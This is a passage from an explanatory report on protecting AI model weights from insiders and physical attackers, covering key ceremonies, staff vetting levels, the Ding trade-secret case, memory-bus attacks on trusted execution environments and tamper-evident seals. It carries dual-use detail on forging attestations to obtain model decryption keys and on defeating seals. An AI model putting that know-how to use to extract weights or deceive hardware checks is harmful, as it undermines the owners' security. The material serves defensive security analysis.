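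To reach the safes, they have to pass through several security tiers. In the original design, described in Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010), the ceremony administrator may enter the first three tiers alone but needs an internal witness as an escort for the fourth and fifth, the ceremony room and the safe room behind it. Slides hosted by Registro.br, Brazil's domain registry, list iris scanners, six-digit PINs, motion and seismic sensors, and X-09 combination locks on the safes. The access system enforces dual occupancy, so nobody can stay in these rooms alone. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, a second administrator and a second witness maintain dual occupancy in the ceremony room while the first pair is in the safe room.

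There are two safes, and a different controller opens each one. One holds the equipment, including the HSMs and a laptop. The other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate an HSM. Each box needs two keys. The administrator has one, and a volunteer called a crypto officer brings the other. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires three of seven crypto officers to activate an HSM. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

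The administrator starts the laptop from a read-only DVD, so an earlier session cannot have left malicious software on the disc. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the next steps. The officers' cards activate the HSM, and the administrator plugs in a USB drive with Verisign's request, which lists the keys that the root key should sign. The program checks the request and displays its details, including the signatures' start and expiry dates. A Verisign representative confirms that the file is the one the company sent. The HSM then signs the keys, and the equipment and cards go back into the safes.

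Everyone follows a written script, and the internal witness records any departure from it. Cameras film the event, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies. This lets people who weren't there check what happened, including people who don't trust ICANN.

The three-of-seven rule balances the risk of theft against the risk that too few officers can attend. If each officer independently had a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least three corrupt officers would be roughly 1 in 30,000. If each independently had a 10% chance of being unable to travel, the chance that fewer than three could come would be about 1 in 5,700. Requiring all seven would protect better against theft, but at the same 10% rate it would fail more than half the time. ICANN also has a backup in which seven other volunteers hold shares of a secret, and five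 of them are needed to recover certain master material, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

Crypto officers' smart cards stay in locked boxes inside ICANN's own safe. The officers hold the keys to the boxes, but a locksmith can drill a box open. A large enough group of ICANN insiders could therefore get the cards without the officers, although they would leave damage and gaps in the recordings. The arrangement protects against ICANN itself partly by making abuse obvious. The physical parts can also break, as when a safe jammed in 2020.

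An AI company couldn't run a model this way, because it would have to gather the officers around thousands of accelerators that run continuously. A ceremony suits things the company rarely uses but many other protections depend on, such as the master key for encrypted weights or the key that signs approved software. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split keys as one technical way to enforce dual authorisation, and they want at least one staff member with the highest clearance to take part in every operation on weights that requires dual authorisation.

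### Five levels of trust

Two-person rules lower the risk from each corrupt employee, and vetting is meant to lower the number of corrupt employees. If vetting halved each employee's chance of being corrupt from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of having at least one corrupt employee in the example would fall from 39% to 22%, and the chance that both members of any fixed pair are corrupt would fall from 0.25% to about 0.06%.

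Thiergart and colleagues give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
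| SenL-2 | Between SenL-1 and SenL-3 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Also accept dual authorisation and report travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, with screening repeated every 13 months | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. The difference between screening every 13 months and every 18 months is small. Even at the shorter interval, someone whom a foreign service recruits a month after screening has about a year before the next one, so the draft relies heavily on monitoring between screenings. This monitoring becomes more intensive at each level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits to close tracking of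 everything a custodian does on restricted systems.

The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough for this. A company can check references and court records, but it can't look up whether an intelligence agency has seen an applicant meet a foreign officer. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs. In California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, applicants have a right to request a copy of some background reports prepared by outside investigators. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate," as quoted in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

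*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes this possible. It directed agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum doesn't require any agency to offer it. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working text for the standard, now sets out two options. A government partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority, while companies could introduce the sensitivity levels themselves.

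One model is a British scheme for defence and security contractors, in which the state vets the employees and their company provides the "aftercare", meaning it continues to manage and support them once they have clearance (UK government, 2021). Managers are more likely than a distant agency to notice that an employee has money troubles or has started to resent the company.

Government vetting fails too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied many secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. The agency responded by announcing a two-person rule for its system administrators, which suggests it did not expect better vetting alone to solve the problem.

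### Insiders at AI companies

Both weight leaks that RAND counted began with authorised copies. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted it online within about a week. In 2024, the head of Mistral blamed the leak of one of the company's models on an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Locks at Meta or Mistral could not have prevented either leak, because each company had sent the weights to people outside its buildings.

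The best-documented insider case at an AI company involved confidential files rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* recounts that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together. According to the original indictment, he copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which made the uploads harder to detect.

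Reports differ on the size of the theft. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* explains that prosecutors first described more than 500 files, a later indictment alleged more than 1,000, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages.

Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about his roles at two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China promoting that company, an intern used his badge several times to make it look as if he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

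In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

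The case tested three of Google's controls. Its monitoring of outgoing data did not stop a year of uploads. Its badge system recorded that a badge had entered the building, but not who was carrying it. An iris scanner would have made the carrier's identity much harder to fake. Google also had to rely on Ding to disclose his outside jobs, as a company using SenL-3 would. The case provides little evidence about two-person rules. Ding's job gave him access to the documents without entering a server hall, and few companies would require a second approval every time an engineer opens a document.

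*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined how companies could protect this kind of knowledge. The experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, including amateurs. This finding applies less directly to model weights because of their size.

Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* reports that Opexus, a software contractor for the US government, hired twin brothers after its background check missed their federal conviction for hacking the State Department. When the company moved to dismiss them in 2025, one of them still had access and deleted an estimated 33 to 96 federal databases within minutes. Opexus is not an AI company, and the article reads partly as an advertisement for continuous vetting. Cutting off access before the dismissal meeting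 and requiring a second person to approve database deletions would probably have helped as much as continuous vetting, at lower cost.

Data centre operators often have only a few of their own staff on site, alongside staff from other organisations, according to NPSA, the UK's authority on protective security. NPSA advises companies to screen contractors and employees who change roles internally, as well as new employees.

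### What the rules cost

Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A locked hall can be left empty, but the draft SL5 standard requires an escort with SenL-5 clearance for every repair technician who lacks it. At a site where parts fail every day, custodians could spend much of their time supervising repairs.

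Dual authorisation makes people wait for approvals. It also loses its value if a company uses it too often, because someone who gets 100 requests a day will start approving them without reading them. A company does better to reserve it for a few actions, such as copying weights or changing who has access to them.

Strict rules on staff can also exclude people the company needs. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for judging people by their contacts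 and conduct instead of their nationality, and for reserving the deepest checks for the few people who could move weights or disable safeguards.

Monitoring employees also raises legal problems. Thiergart and colleagues list its feasibility in California and Illinois among their open questions. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or iris scans. The NIST guidance they reproduce encourages companies to use personnel records to spot warning signs such as disputes with colleagues, but also warns of serious privacy concerns. An employee who knows a quarrel with a manager may go into a security file has a reason to keep quiet about problems. NPSA warns that poor management can erode loyalty, and employees may well see heavy surveillance as poor management.

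Some scientists have fought vetting in court. In 2007, 28 contract employees at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sued over new background checks that asked about drug treatment and invited open-ended comments from referees. They had worked there for years in jobs that NASA classed as low-risk. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2011.

The best-known objections at AI companies have been to restrictions on speech. In 2024, after former employees protested, OpenAI dropped agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from warning the public about risks. A SenL-5 custodian would work under stricter agreements than most of these employees had, and would be one of the few people able to see whether the company was following its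 safety rules.

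## What someone standing at the server can do

Repairs, deliveries and inspections put people within reach of a server, and vetting or escorting everyone is expensive. Much of that effort would be unnecessary if the hardware used encryption to protect a running model even from someone who had opened the server. Chip makers sell something close to this, the trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware feature behind confidential computing. But in September and October 2025, researchers published three ways to defeat TEEs with physical access, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000.

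### How a TEE protects a running model

Suppose a company wants to run its model in somebody else's data centre. It encrypts the weights, copies them to a server there and keeps the decryption key on its own computer.

The server then starts the company's software inside a TEE. The processor sets aside a region of memory for that software and blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. It also encrypts whatever the software writes to the memory modules, using a key that stays inside the processor. Intel's SGX protects part or all of a single program this way, in a region that Intel calls an enclave. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

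Memory encryption defeats some physical attacks. In 2008, a Princeton-led team showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, and for longer when they are cold, so a thief could carry readable data out of the room. A thief who takes the memory modules from a trusted execution environment (TEE) gets only encrypted data.

Before the company sends the decryption key, it needs to know that its software is running in a TEE. Otherwise the administrator could start the same software on an unprotected server and copy the key when it arrived. The company checks this through attestation, a chip's signed statement about its identity and the code it is running. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the process. The chip uses an attestation key to sign a report on the TEE and the machine, which includes a fingerprint of the code. The manufacturer issues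 certificates showing that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. The company's computer checks the signature and the certificates, and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, where the software decrypts the weights.

The attestation key is therefore as valuable as the decryption key. Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a convincing statement about a TEE that doesn't exist, and the company's computer will then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

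Large models run on accelerators, which need their own protection. According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic over PCIe and between GPUs. This should stop the PCIe eavesdropping that has revealed entire models in experiments. The mode doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory, because that would slow every calculation too much. It only controls which software may read the weights there.

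The GPU also depends on the processor next to it, where the software that loads the weights and controls the GPU runs inside a protected virtual machine. A GPU can attest that it is genuine and in confidential mode, but the model's owner also needs proof that protected software on the same machine controls it. That proof has to come from the processor's TEE. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers behind one of the 2025 attacks call these virtual machines the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system.

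Most AI servers run without any of these protections, so an intruder has no TEE to defeat. *CloakLM* reports that TEE protection adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20% and gives this as the reason most companies that serve models leave it off.

### The same data, the same ciphertext

All three attacks exploit the same weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The processor encrypts data using a secret key and the address where the data will be stored. The key doesn't change from one write to the next, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

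Suppose a program records the answers to a yes-or-no question, one after another, at the same memory address. The encryption always turns "yes" into one string of gibberish and "no" into another. An observer can't decrypt either string, but if she learns the true answer once, she can work out all the others. Encryption that mixed in a new number at every write would prevent this, because two yeses would no longer look alike.

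Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did vary its encryption at every write, but it could protect at most 512 MB of memory, too little for a large AI model. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail*, a conference poster about their attack, that Intel moved to the weaker method on servers to raise this limit to 1 TB.

An observer can build such a dictionary only for data with few possible values, which makes model weights a poor target. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. If each weight takes two bytes, a block holds eight of them and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list.

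Cryptographic keys should be hard to guess, but signing software works through its secret numbers in small pieces. If it handles a 256-bit number four bits at a time, there are 64 pieces with 16 possible values each. An observer who can recognise each piece separately needs at most 64 × 16, or 1,024, comparisons instead of trying up to 2²⁵⁶ numbers.

### Three attacks with cheap equipment

Each team placed a small circuit, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

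| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard, control of the operating system, a device costing under €50 | Contents of SGX-protected memory, and a false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Access to the server, control over how the enclave runs, equipment costing under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
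| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Access to the server's memory, a modified operating system, equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Its interposer redirects memory accesses, so the processor tries to read one address and gets the contents of another. The processor decrypts whatever arrives, because its encryption doesn't check that the data has stayed in place. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* explains that the researchers obtained a valid attestation for a virtual machine with a back door on an AMD server. A model's owner who relied on that attestation would have sent the decryption key to the attacker's software. SecurityWeek reports that the team published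 everything needed to build the device, so copying the attack takes much less skill than inventing it did.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. The team used the dictionary method to recover an SGX server's attestation key, and told The Hacker News (2025) that a thief with such a key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection. Each processor has its own key, so one theft exposes only one processor's identity. But Keysight points out that someone checking an attestation can't tell whether its key has been stolen, which makes every SGX attestation of this kind harder to trust. This is a bigger problem for a service that accepts any genuine Intel processor than for a company that keeps a list of its own processors.

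Researchers from the same two universities, with a colleague from the company Synkhronix, then extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail. This made the newest TEEs vulnerable to the attack, including the ones that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on. The team extracted keys from Intel machines that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status, so the available updates would not have protected them. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the software that manages virtual machines, but someone who reads the memory wires directly can still see it.

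In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already snooped on memory to work out which parts of it a protected program was using, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of earlier equipment at around $170,000, and built theirs from second-hand parts for less than a hundredth of that. At that price, defenders can no longer assume that only a state or a well-funded laboratory could do this.

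The attacker still needs both physical access and control of the server's software. A repair technician normally has only physical access, and a remote hacker who has taken over the operating system has only control of the software. A dishonest cloud provider has both. A company that runs its own servers can make these attacks harder by having different people handle the hardware and administer the servers. An attacker would then have to recruit someone from each group or break into the server's software as well.

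That separation may not always help. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) attacked Arm processors by making two addresses lead to the same memory, as Battering RAM does. They showed for the first time that such an attack can work without access to the core of the operating system. Their targets were the Linux kernel and Arm's TrustZone, an older TEE, so the result doesn't carry over directly to AI servers.

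### What this means for a model's weights

Chuang and colleagues tested their stolen keys on software that runs AI workloads in Intel's and NVIDIA's protected modes. They could pass off the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. This let them run a programming notebook and a language model's chat interface outside any trusted execution environment (TEE) while both still passed the checks. Even a customer who had carefully verified the attestation would have typed private text into an unprotected machine.

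A thief could use the same trick to get weights. He would forge an attestation, receive the decryption key and decrypt the files on an ordinary computer, without touching an accelerator's memory. But this would work only if the model's owner were willing to send its weights to his machine. A company that uses only its own data centres can refuse every processor it doesn't recognise, so it is less exposed than one that rents capacity from many providers or lets customers run its model on their own premises.

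The researchers demonstrated the false attestation and the unprotected workloads, but they did not steal a commercial model. None of the three teams read weights out of an accelerator's own memory. Doing so would probably take more specialised equipment and more time, because that memory has no slot for an interposer.

No public work in 2026 appears to have closed that gap. *CloakLM*, from June, warns about hardware probing but does not demonstrate it. It cites an earlier attack, TunnelS, which copied accelerator memory at high speed without interrupting the model, but TunnelS used altered driver software rather than a probe. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, another attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights in 2024 by studying ciphertext. That must have involved a processor's memory, since accelerator memory contains no ciphertext. The absence of a published attack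 is only weak reassurance, since a state would keep such a method secret.

Attackers can also undermine attestation without physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how to use software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, a generation launched in 2021. A locked door would not protect the attestation key on those processors from an attacker who got in over the network.

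### Whether hostile hosts were part of the bargain

Intel said that attacks like Battering RAM and WireTap fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, as it had stated in 2021, so it didn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Its notice on the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), left that position unchanged. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

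The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A TEE is supposed to separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, so that a customer can use a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider see the data. But the provider owns the building and employs the people who open the servers, so a customer who has to trust those people still has to trust the provider.

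The makers did publish the exclusion, and their TEEs still help protect against hackers and administrators who attack through software. But AMD's exclusion is in a table in a technical paper, and a customer who hears that a TEE keeps the provider out could easily miss that this covers the provider's software and not its technicians. Attestation shows that a connection ends in a genuine TEE but gives no details of the machine's surroundings, a limitation that *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out months before the attacks.

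Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain projects, some of which let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that passes attestation. One of these, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars a month. The operator of such a machine may be the person the TEE is supposed to keep out, and he can work on it at home for as long as he likes. An AI company that rents from a large cloud provider is much better protected, mainly because the provider has guards, locks and a reputation to lose.

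### Fixes that depend on the locks

Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. Stronger encryption would require new hardware, and nobody has yet shown how to provide it for a terabyte of memory at an acceptable speed. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

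Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer a partial remedy, an integrity mode that checks whether someone has tampered with the contents of memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, which move data around. It shouldn't be expected to stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which read data without changing it.

Most of the other work has gone into proving who controls a machine. Processors have unique identifiers, so an owner can vouch for its own machines by signing a list of them. A customer then checks both that the TEE is genuine and that the machine belongs to an organisation it trusts. Sakurai, who designed one of these schemes, compares it with four rivals:

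| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | AMD processors only, and in principle only for cloud providers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a software version of one | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for each signed statement from the security chip |
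| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Registering a machine can require a witness on site, and needs a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | The machine's owner | About 5 milliseconds per check, in a prototype |

Intel already ships its scheme as part of its attestation software. A half-second delay at the start would hardly affect an AI company's server that loads a model and runs it for days, so the effort of registering and tracking machines is likely to matter more than the speed of the check.

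None of these schemes stops an interposer from working. They let the model's owner find out whose building the machine is in, but the owner still has to trust that building's locks and staff. Sakurai's threat model excludes anyone who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping such people away. A company that uses encryption would therefore still need to pay for guards.

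The list of approved machines also makes each machine on it a more attractive target. An attestation key that an attacker extracts from his own server fails the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip that isn't on the list. A key from a listed server would pass wherever the attacker used it, until the owner discovered the theft and took that server off the list. That might take a long time, since KU Leuven's researchers say their attack leaves no trace.

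### Who gets a few minutes with the hardware

KU Leuven cites data-centre maintenance staff as an example of who could carry out such an attack. A technician replacing a faulty memory module has a good reason to switch off the server and open it, and a supervisor watching from a few feet away may not notice one extra circuit board. Inspecting the memory slots after every repair would catch a device left behind, but not one already used and removed. An enclosure that detects tampering could also block an interposer. In a building shared by several companies, the operator also has to consider the other tenants' technicians.

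Some attacks are much easier than others to carry out during a short visit. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded memory traffic with a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that has to stay connected while the attack runs. This method suits someone who owns the server or can take it away, because the instrument would be hard to hide in a working data hall. Battering RAM uses a small board, which is closer to something a visitor could leave in place.

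Cleaners and guards have fewer excuses to open a server, but they often work at night, when few other people are around. In 2004, a security supervisor at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui let hackers into the building, where they installed software that recorded what employees typed. The hackers used stolen passwords to try to transfer £229 million, but failed because they filled in the transfer forms incorrectly. The supervisor didn't need any technical skill. Locked cabinets inside the hall help protect servers from cleaners and guards, as long as the guards don't also have the keys.

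Shippers can have a server to themselves for hours or days. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on. Thefts of computing equipment from lorries in 2026 show that ordinary criminals can reach shipments too, although a missing server is much easier to notice than one that arrives with an extra part.

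Someone who handles a server before delivery could also extract its attestation key and wait until the new owner adds the machine to its list. Sakurai suggests that owners reset the relevant information when they install a machine, so that anything an attacker learned earlier becomes useless. Intel's SGX supports this. A reset wouldn't remove a device hidden in the server, so the owner also has to inspect the hardware.

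People who handle discarded equipment have the most time to work on it. If a company sells a server and forgets to take it off the list, the buyer can work undisturbed on a machine that still passes as the company's own. Sakurai's scheme therefore lets the owner revoke a machine's certificate when it leaves service, without waiting for the manufacturer. This works only if the people who dispose of servers tell the people who maintain the list.

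Drives keep their contents without power, so they need separate treatment. A drive that has failed in a server may still be readable in a laboratory, so a company that returns it under warranty could be sending away a copy of the weights. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined a Morgan Stanley business $35 million over its handling of customer data. The firm had hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, though the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the equipment ended up on an internet auction site with customers' records still on it. Some of the firm's other servers had built-in encryption that would have protected the data, but the firm had left it off for years.

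## Seals and enclosures that detect tampering

An ordinary server works just as well after someone has opened it and added an interposer, so its owner may never find out. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in small devices that hold cryptographic keys and in containers of nuclear material. Their designs differ in what happens when a determined attacker has uninterrupted access for a couple of days.

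A tamper-resistant device, like the barriers around a building, slows an attacker down but does not stop one who has enough time. It may have a thick steel case, or hard resin that damages the chips when the attacker tries to remove it.

An intruder may get into a tamper-evident device within minutes, but he leaves traces that an inspector can find. The device doesn't stop the intrusion, so it helps only if someone later examines it, recognises the traces and can still respond. An owner who finds an interposer can take the server out of service, but can't get back a model that the intruder has copied.

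A tamper-responding device detects tampering and acts at once, usually by erasing its secret keys, so the intruder is left with encrypted data and no key to read it. This doesn't require guards nearby or a later inspection, but the sensors need constant power and have to trigger the response before the intruder can get the keys.

### Inside a hardware security module

The hardware security module (HSM) is the best-developed tamper-responding device. Banks use HSMs to protect the keys behind card payments, and ICANN uses them for the internet's root key. In a typical high-end design, the manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a thin sheet printed with long, winding conductive tracks. The tracks lie so close together that a drill or probe should cut one or connect two. The manufacturer then sets the package in resin, so trying to peel the sheet away tears the tracks.

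A monitoring circuit measures this mesh continuously. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe designs that track the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Either value changes when someone disturbs the mesh.

Some attacks don't go through the mesh. For example, an attacker might first freeze the module so that the keys stay in its memory longer after it loses power. Designers therefore add sensors for temperature, rate of temperature change, radiation, laser light and abnormal voltage. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading out several sensors that can each trigger the alarm, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

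A battery keeps the sensors running while the module is unplugged. If the battery runs down, the module has to lose its keys, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the sensors to stop and then open it.

The erasure is fast because the module only has to erase a master key, which it uses to encrypt its other data and keeps in a small battery-powered memory. When the alarm goes off, a circuit wipes that memory, and all the data encrypted with the key becomes unreadable, regardless of its size. A careful owner keeps a backup of the key in another HSM, so recovering from a false alarm takes some work and perhaps a new module.

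The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Its main physical requirements are:

| Level | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating, and no protection against tampering |
| 2 | A coating, case or seals that show tampering, and no view of the internal parts through gaps |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong case, a circuit that erases secrets when someone opens a cover, vents that block probes, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or proof that they don't weaken security |
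| 4 | A protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases secrets, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters most when an attacker drills into the device. A Level 3 device must respond when someone opens its lid, but it might not respond to a hole drilled through its side. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, although the standard is meant to defend against the most capable states. If those devices only meet Level 3, the locked rooms around them would have to provide the missing protection against drilling.

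Unlike GSA's ratings for combination locks, the FIPS levels don't state how many hours of expert attack a device can withstand. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken one, but the makers publish little about how they work. In 2001, the Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted a key from an older IBM module by exploiting a flaw in its banking software. They left the mesh alone, so their result shows little about the enclosure's strength, but it does show that an attacker may not need to touch the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably get through the best enclosures available, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

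### The seal, the record and the inspector

Seals cost much less. A seal may be a numbered strip, a wire loop or an adhesive label. Roger Johnston, who led a team that tested security devices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that a seal records entry but does not prevent it.

A seal, whether a strip or a wire loop, detects tampering only if people use it correctly. Someone has to fit it properly and record its number. Later, an inspector has to compare the seal with that record and know what a disturbed one looks like, and the organisation has to act on the findings. Johnston calls all of this the use protocol, which also covers everything from buying and storing the seals to disposing of them. A data centre that puts numbered seals on its server cages but never checks the numbers would detect an intruder only if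 they left a broken seal behind.

Johnston defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing the container, with the same seal or a copy, without being detected. Cutting the seal off doesn't count, because the next inspector will see that it is gone.

His team defeated every seal it tested. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported on 94 seals, which they studied partly because computers and storage media are so easy to tamper with. By 2002, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, had analysed 198 and demonstrated 289 attacks, all with low-tech methods available to almost anyone. In 2006, Johnston, in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave these results for 244 designs:

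| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |

More than half of these designs were in use for critical applications, and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price correlated only very weakly with the time needed to defeat a seal. On the trend line through the team's 393 attacks, an extra $100 added about 27 seconds.

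The times come from specialists, and a burglar trying an attack for the first time in a guarded data hall would probably do worse. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) report in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* that becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. But attackers practice elsewhere, on seals they can often buy, so the defender gets no extra warning, and a technician working at a server cage can easily find the 43 seconds needed to carry out the attack.

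The team thought that seals are worth using but that most users use them badly. Johnston reported in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 27% had feasible but harder ones. Many of these involve training inspectors with examples of attacked seals. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found that users almost never adopt such countermeasures.

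Johnston later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, where he and Warner wrote *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They argued that many seal programmes are "largely Security Theater", meaning that they look like security but would hardly hinder an attacker. They listed 25 warning signs, such as great confidence in a device that no sceptic has examined, and judged that 64% of the signs often apply to nuclear seal programmes and 24% to the two-person rule. They admit that calling something security theater is a value judgement, and the percentages are their own impressions, not measurements. They also consider adhesive seals and mechanical tamper switches about as good as no tamper detection, yet a device can meet Level 2 of FIPS 140-3 with seals.

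Johnston's team proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret showing that nobody has opened the container and erase it upon opening. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has no evidence to hide, and can't restore the secret because he never knew it. One prototype generated a code that changed over time, and destroyed all its future codes when someone opened the box. Its parts cost less than $8. A hardware security module (HSM) that erases its signing key when someone tampers with it works on the same principle, since a later valid signature shows that the key has survived. The team designed the anti-evidence seals itself, so its favorable claims about them need independent testing.

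### How nuclear inspectors use seals

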